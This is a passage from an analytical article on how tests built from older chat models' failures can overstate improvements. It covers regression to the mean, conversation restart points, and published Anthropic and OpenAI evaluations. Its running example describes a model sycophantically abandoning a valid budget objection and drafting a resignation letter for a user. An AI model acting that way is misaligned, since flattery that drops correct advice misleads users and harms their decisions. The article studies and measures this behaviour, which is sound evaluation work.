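For a study of stop signs in San Francisco, researchers needed accident counts from more than 1,000 junctions that the city had not changed. Hauer recalls that they had to dig the old records out of the City Hall basement and code them by hand. A team that is about to retire a chat model can avoid this by saving the following:

- **The whole candidate pool**, including the prompts that passed, with the exact wording and any earlier turns of the conversation.
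- **Every reply in full**, with its label, its date and its place in the order of draws, so that later testers can see how many attempts each prompt had and which reply led to its selection.
- **Repeated draws** from a random sample of the pool, or from all of it if the team can afford them.
- **The settings**, including the model version, system prompt, temperature, length limit and means of access.
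- **The judge's version and instructions**, with some replies that people have labelled, to check whether a later judge applies the same standard.

The passes are especially valuable because they allow a comparison that doesn't depend on ρ. The old model failed 25% of the full pool on its first run, before any selection. If the new system fails 15% of the same 1,000 prompts, with the same settings and judge, the improvement across the pool is 10 ± 3 points.

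The team should rerun the 250 failed prompts before shutting the model down, so that it can measure the effect on them as well. Five new replies to each prompt would take 1,250 requests and give the old model's average failure rate on that list to within about 2.4 points. Later testers could use those replies as the baseline for any new system they run on the same list under the same conditions.

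## How published tests on real conversations measure up

OpenAI and Anthropic (which develops the Claude models) test new models on conversations that older models handled badly. A real conversation usually has several turns, so the company has to decide at which point the new model takes over. That choice determines whether the test recreates the situation in which the older model failed or measures something else.

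### Where the conversation restarts

Suppose the café owner's conversation continued. She pasted in her budget, and the model pointed out that the rent was missing. She replied that her accountant brother-in-law had approved the numbers and that she needed support, not criticism. The model then withdrew its objection and called the budget solid, which was the sycophantic reply. When she wrote that she would resign in the morning and asked what to tell her boss, the model drafted a cheerful letter.

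A team has 1,000 conversations like this from the unmodified model, with the same spread of failure rates as the example pool. The judge reads only the reply to the user's objection and labels 250 of these replies sycophantic. The team wants to test a system prompt that tells the model to stand by what it has said unless the user offers new evidence.

The team restarts a conversation by prefilling, which means giving the model the earlier turns as if it had written the assistant's replies and having it continue. If the team cuts each conversation just before the sycophantic reply, the model answers the user's objection again. This generates a new version of the reply that put the conversation on the list, so regression to the mean applies as it does to single prompts. The unmodified model fails 50% of the time instead of 100%. If the system prompt cuts every failure rate by 40%, the model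 fails 30% of the time with it. The test doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the missing rent on its own, because the earlier turns already mention it.

If the team cuts the conversation after the sycophantic reply, the model reads that reply as its own and answers the message about resigning. The test then measures recovery, which is whether the model returns to the missing rent before the user gives up her job. Resampling can't remove the original failure, because it stays in the text on every run. But the 100% failure rate from selection can't serve as the baseline, because it describes a different reply. The team has to measure how often the unmodified model fails to recover.

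The log may already contain that information. If the judge looked only at the reply before the letter to the boss when selecting the conversation, the letter is a held-out draw. If the judge read whole conversations and flagged any that contained sycophancy, the letter may have influenced the selection, and the team needs fresh draws.

A system prompt can help in one of these tests and hurt in the other, because a model that sticks to its earlier statements may also stick to its earlier flattery. Suppose the unmodified model fails to recover in 80% of the restarted conversations, and in 90% with the system prompt. The system prompt looks harmful on this test, but it also reduces how often the model gives in, from 50% of conversations to 30%. If each version's chance of recovery is the same in every conversation, the unmodified model gives in and fails to recover in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of conversations,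 compared with 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% with the system prompt.

Some recoveries may only be models returning to their usual answers, as happened in Huang and Zhang's replays. A newer model that rarely flatters could drop an older model's flattery in the same way. It may be less likely to drop its own flattery, because that is what it already tended to produce in that conversation.

The team can also start again from the café owner's first message and have another model play her from then on. The simulated user writes new objections, so the rerun repeats her situation but not the exact words that made the model give in. Suppose that, of the variance of 0.0625 in the pool's failure rates, 0.0375 comes from the users' situations and 0.025 from the wording of their later messages. Only the first part carries over to the rerun, so the unmodified model fails

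0.25 + 0.0375 / 0.25 = 40%

of the time, and the false fall grows from 50 points to 60. This assumes that the simulated user presses as hard as the real ones did. A gentler one would lower the failure rate further, so both arms need the same simulated user.

| Where the test restarts | What is new | Unmodified model fails | Fails with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sycophantic reply | The reply to the user's objection | 50% | 30% |
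| After the sycophantic reply | The reply to the user's next message | 80% | 90% |
| At the first message, with a simulated user | Every reply and every later user message | 40% | 24% |

New user messages can also change which reply is right. If the simulated café owner mentions that her aunt owns the building and charges no rent, the model should drop its objection. Pulipaka and colleagues, whose benchmark uses a simulated user, count it as a failure if the model refuses to change its position in such cases. To keep the conversations comparable, they give the simulated user a plan with arguments for each of five messages, which the simulated user adapts to the model's replies.

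Their rule of preferring the failed scenario in each pair also reduces the false fall. If a tester applied it to random pairs of prompts from the example pool, about 44% of the chosen prompts would have failed at selection and about 31% would fail on a rerun, a false fall of 12.5 points instead of 50. The score could also rise, because it would start well below 100%.

### Anthropic's tests in December 2025

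In December 2025, Anthropic reported two tests that prefill models with real conversations users had shared through the feedback button. One set contained conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded less appropriately. Anthropic says the aim is to find out whether a newer model can "recover from a less aligned version of itself", so the test restarts the conversation after the failure.

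Anthropic also ran an earlier model, Opus 4.1, on this test, so the comparison doesn't use the replies that got the conversations onto the list. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately on this test and on two others that Anthropic built from invented situations.

| Self-harm test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
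| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Anthropic calls the prefilled conversations a harder test. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did worse on them than on the multi-turn scenarios, but Opus 4.5 did slightly better. Opus 4.5 may be especially good at recovering. The conversations also came from older models, so they may emphasise those models' weaknesses, which Opus 4.1 is more likely to share. Anthropic doesn't name the older models, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4.1 was one of them. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole 55-point gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, because the false advantage in the earlier table reached 50 points only when the two models' failure rates were unrelated.

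The original replies would also have been a poor baseline because Anthropic ran its self-harm tests without the system prompt that Claude has on the company's website, where users have their conversations. Even an unchanged model might therefore respond differently in the test. Comparing models that were all run without the system prompt avoids this problem.

The main text doesn't give the number of conversations, which a reader needs to judge how precise the scores are. With 100 conversations, for example, the 95% margins would be about ±6 points for Opus 4.5 and ±9 for Sonnet 4.5.

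For the sycophancy test, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. It did not select them for bad replies, so there is no starting failure rate of 100% that could fall by chance. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37%. Anthropic reports no older model's result on this set, so the scores can be used to compare these three models but not to tell whether Claude has improved.

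Some of the conversations may have contained nothing to correct, so Opus 4.5 was not necessarily sycophantic in the other 90%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored such conversations. Judging by Haiku's result, at least 37% did contain something to correct, in which case Opus 4.5 corrected between 10% and 27% of the conversations that needed it. The upper figure could be higher if the judge gave Haiku credit for unnecessary corrections, which is possible because Anthropic found that Haiku's pushback can sometimes feel excessive.

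The same three models did well in another test, which started each conversation from the beginning. One Claude model played the user for dozens of exchanges, and a separate model graded the result. All three scored 70% to 85% lower (better) on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. A model can therefore improve in new conversations and still seldom recover from flattery in an old one, as in the café example. Anthropic thinks the scores on the prefilled conversations reflect a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and had reduced the tendency to push back in Opus 4.5.

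### Anthropic's test in April 2026

Four months later, Anthropic published a test on conversations that it had selected for sycophancy. The underlying study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), began with a random sample of 1 million conversations. In about 38,000 of them, people asked for advice on personal decisions, such as whether to take a job. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

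Pushback from users seemed to be part of the cause. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of the others, and users pushed back more often about relationships than about other topics. Anthropic identified ways that users pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding large amounts of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship scenarios based on them. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them.

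Anthropic tested new models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, on personal guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It prefilled each new model with part of the conversation and graded the response. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also had lower rates across all personal guidance.

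The comparison appears to avoid the false drop in sycophancy that selection can cause. According to the chart's caption, the models were graded on "the new response", which suggests that Opus 4.6 also continued the conversations instead of keeping its old score. Anthropic doesn't state this separately for Opus 4.6.

The restart point is also not fully clear. Anthropic writes that the sycophantic text makes it harder for the model to change direction, so at least one sycophantic reply probably remains in the conversation. But some conversations may contain several. If the conversation were cut between two of them, the first would remain and the model would generate the second again, so the test would measure a mixture of recovery and repeated failure.

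A test can also show a false improvement if the tester selects long conversations that contain a sycophantic reply but reruns only one reply from each. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), a news report on the study, gives an average of 22 turns for relationship conversations. Suppose this means 11 replies from Claude, each with an independent 2.6% chance of being sycophantic. About 25% of conversations would then contain at least one sycophantic reply. If a tester picked those conversations and had the same model rewrite one random reply in each, only 2.6% of the new replies would be sycophantic, although every original conversation had contained a failure.

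Anthropic's comparison between models doesn't have this problem if each model wrote one response from the same point in the conversation. But the rates in this test aren't comparable with the 25% in ordinary relationship conversations, because the 25% is the share of conversations with sycophancy anywhere in them, while the test grades one new response.

It would help to know whether Opus 4.6 supplied any of the selected failures. Anthropic attributes them to "prior generations of models", and the sycophantic replies in both examples it describes came from Sonnet 4.6. ThePrint adds that the company drew on 100,000 feedback conversations from March and April 2026. Those dates make Opus 4.6 a possible source, but neither Anthropic nor ThePrint confirms it.

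If Opus 4.6 did supply the failures, the list would over-represent its particular weaknesses and give Opus 4.7 a false advantage. If the test redrew the sycophantic reply, the example pool gives a rough idea of how large that advantage could be. With an average failure rate of 25% and a repeatability of 1/3, the advantage alone would halve the failure rate only if the two models' failure rates were unrelated. With an average of 9% and the same repeatability, it would do so at a correlation of 0.35. Successive versions of a model are presumably more alike than that, so the selection may have exaggerated the improvement but is unlikely to have created all of it.

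Even if the models really differ, the new training data may not be the cause. Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between model generations, and that "without a counterfactual we can't make causal claims" about how much the data contributed. To measure that contribution, the company would have to train two copies of Opus 4.7, one with the relationship scenarios and one without, and run both on the same conversations.

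The error bars in Anthropic's chart are Wilson intervals. If a model fails a share *f* of *n* conversations, the 95% Wilson interval is

( *f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The Wilson interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it works better than the usual margin for small samples. But it is calculated for each model separately, so it doesn't account for both models having continued the same conversations. Suppose an intervention lowers the failure rate on the example's 250 kept prompts from 50% to 40% by cutting every *p* by a fifth. The two Wilson intervals would run from 44% to 56% and from 34% to 46%. A reader who relied on their overlap would miss the improvement, even though the paired difference of 10 ± 7.7 points would be statistically significant.

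Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the automatic grading, and Anthropic's staff checked a small number of its labels on conversations that users had shared. The text omits the number of conversations in the test and the two models' exact failure rates. The published result supports the claim that Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 when continuing conversations of this kind. Anthropic would need a new random sample of conversations with Opus 4.7 to show how much sycophancy fell in ordinary use.

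Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's results on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, in its summary, as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarizes results on the same topics as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Each description covers many tests at once, so neither can extend the April comparison to the newer models.

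### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI compares its models on the harder test set described at the start, which it calls the Production Benchmarks. They cover disallowed content such as gore and hate, not sycophancy, but OpenAI also built them around existing models' less-than-ideal replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into failure rates.

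| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Marked as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 7.5% | 6.6% | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 7.3% | 4.3% | No |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 5.7% | No |
| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | No |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 12.2% | No |
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | No |

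The newer model failed more often in six of the eight categories, and OpenAI marks two of those increases as statistically significant. A test set built from older models' failures should, if anything, favour the newer model, so that bias probably doesn't explain the increases. OpenAI reports that the product has an additional safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users. The test ran without such safeguards, so its failure rates apply to the model and not the whole product.

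OpenAI's baseline is the values it reports for the latest versions of the older models, not the failures it used to build the test. The company warns that these values may differ slightly from those it published at launch. It uses an exact McNemar's test to compare the two models' results on the same conversations, but doesn't state whether it ran both models at the same time.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The 7.7-point rise in the failure rate for hate was not significant, though the smaller 5.1-point rise for sexual content was. The categories may differ in size or in how many results changed in each direction, but the table gives neither number.

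The scores for extremism suggest that some categories are small. The four models in OpenAI's table passed 100%, 98.1%, 100% and 94.3% of the time. If each conversation counts once, these figures fit a set of 53 conversations, with one failure by GPT-5.2 Instant and three by GPT-5.5 Instant. A set of 106 would also fit, but then GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed six conversations that GPT-5.3 Instant passed, while the reverse never happened. That difference would be significant at the 5% level, and OpenAI doesn't mark it as such. In a set of 53, only three results would differ between the two models, and chance alone would make all three go the same way a quarter of the time.

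OpenAI also doesn't name the models that supplied the difficult cases or say how many replies it used to choose each one. It describes the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data", so they may be rewritten versions of real ones. The cases were chosen because replies were less than ideal, but the test counts only replies that break a policy, so even the models that supplied the cases might have started with a failure rate below 100%.

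The same document includes tests with a simulated user, on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. For emotional reliance, this was 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 96.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI found the difference not significant. The share of conversations with a violation could be much higher than the share of messages with one. For example, if each conversation had ten messages from the model and 3.7% of all messages broke a policy, about 31% of conversations would contain a violation if violations occurred independently, but only 3.7% would if every message in the affected conversations broke a policy.

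OpenAI also has a set of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, which resembles Anthropic's feedback set. GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer errors on it than GPT-5.3 Instant. It also improved on two other sets, one of conversations with many factual claims and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. These improvements make it less likely that the result on flagged conversations came only from selecting older models' errors. But all three sets are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

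### What a published test should disclose

Users' conversations are usually private, so outside researchers can't repeat these tests and have to rely on the published descriptions. The table compares three of these descriptions on the details that affect a before-and-after comparison.

| Detail | Anthropic, self-harm, December 2025 | Anthropic, sycophancy, April 2026 | OpenAI, Production Benchmarks, May 2026 |
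|---|---|---|---|
| Models that supplied the cases | Older Claude models, unnamed | Earlier Claude models; examples from Sonnet 4.6 | Existing models, unnamed |
| Number of conversations | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Not given with the scores |
| Bad reply left in the conversation | Yes | Apparently | Not stated |
| New replies from the older model | Yes, from Opus 4.1 | Apparently, from Opus 4.6 | Yes, from its latest version |
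| Uncertainty | Not in the main text | Separate interval for each model | Paired test |

A missing detail leaves readers unable to rule out a mistake, but it doesn't show that the company made one. The most important detail is whether the older model wrote new replies, because without them the whole fall could be regression to the mean. The second most important is the point where the conversation restarts, since it determines whether the score measures giving in or failing to recover.

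A company can disclose all this without publishing any private conversations. For the worked example, with five new replies per conversation in each arm, the description could read:

> We ran the old model once on each of 1,000 conversations and kept the 250 in which the judge labelled the final reply sycophantic. We removed that reply, and the old and new models each wrote five replacements in the same period and with the same settings. The same judge labelled all the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The old model failed 50% of the time and the new model 30%, a fall of 20 ± 3.6 points. We repeated this with 250 conversations chosen at random from those that had passed. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 1,000 conversations, we estimate that the overall failure rate fell from 25% to 15%, or by 10 ± 2.1 points.

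The company should also report where the 1,000 conversations came from and how often the judge agreed with people. If the conversations came from a feedback button, for example, even the weighted result describes only those that users chose to share.
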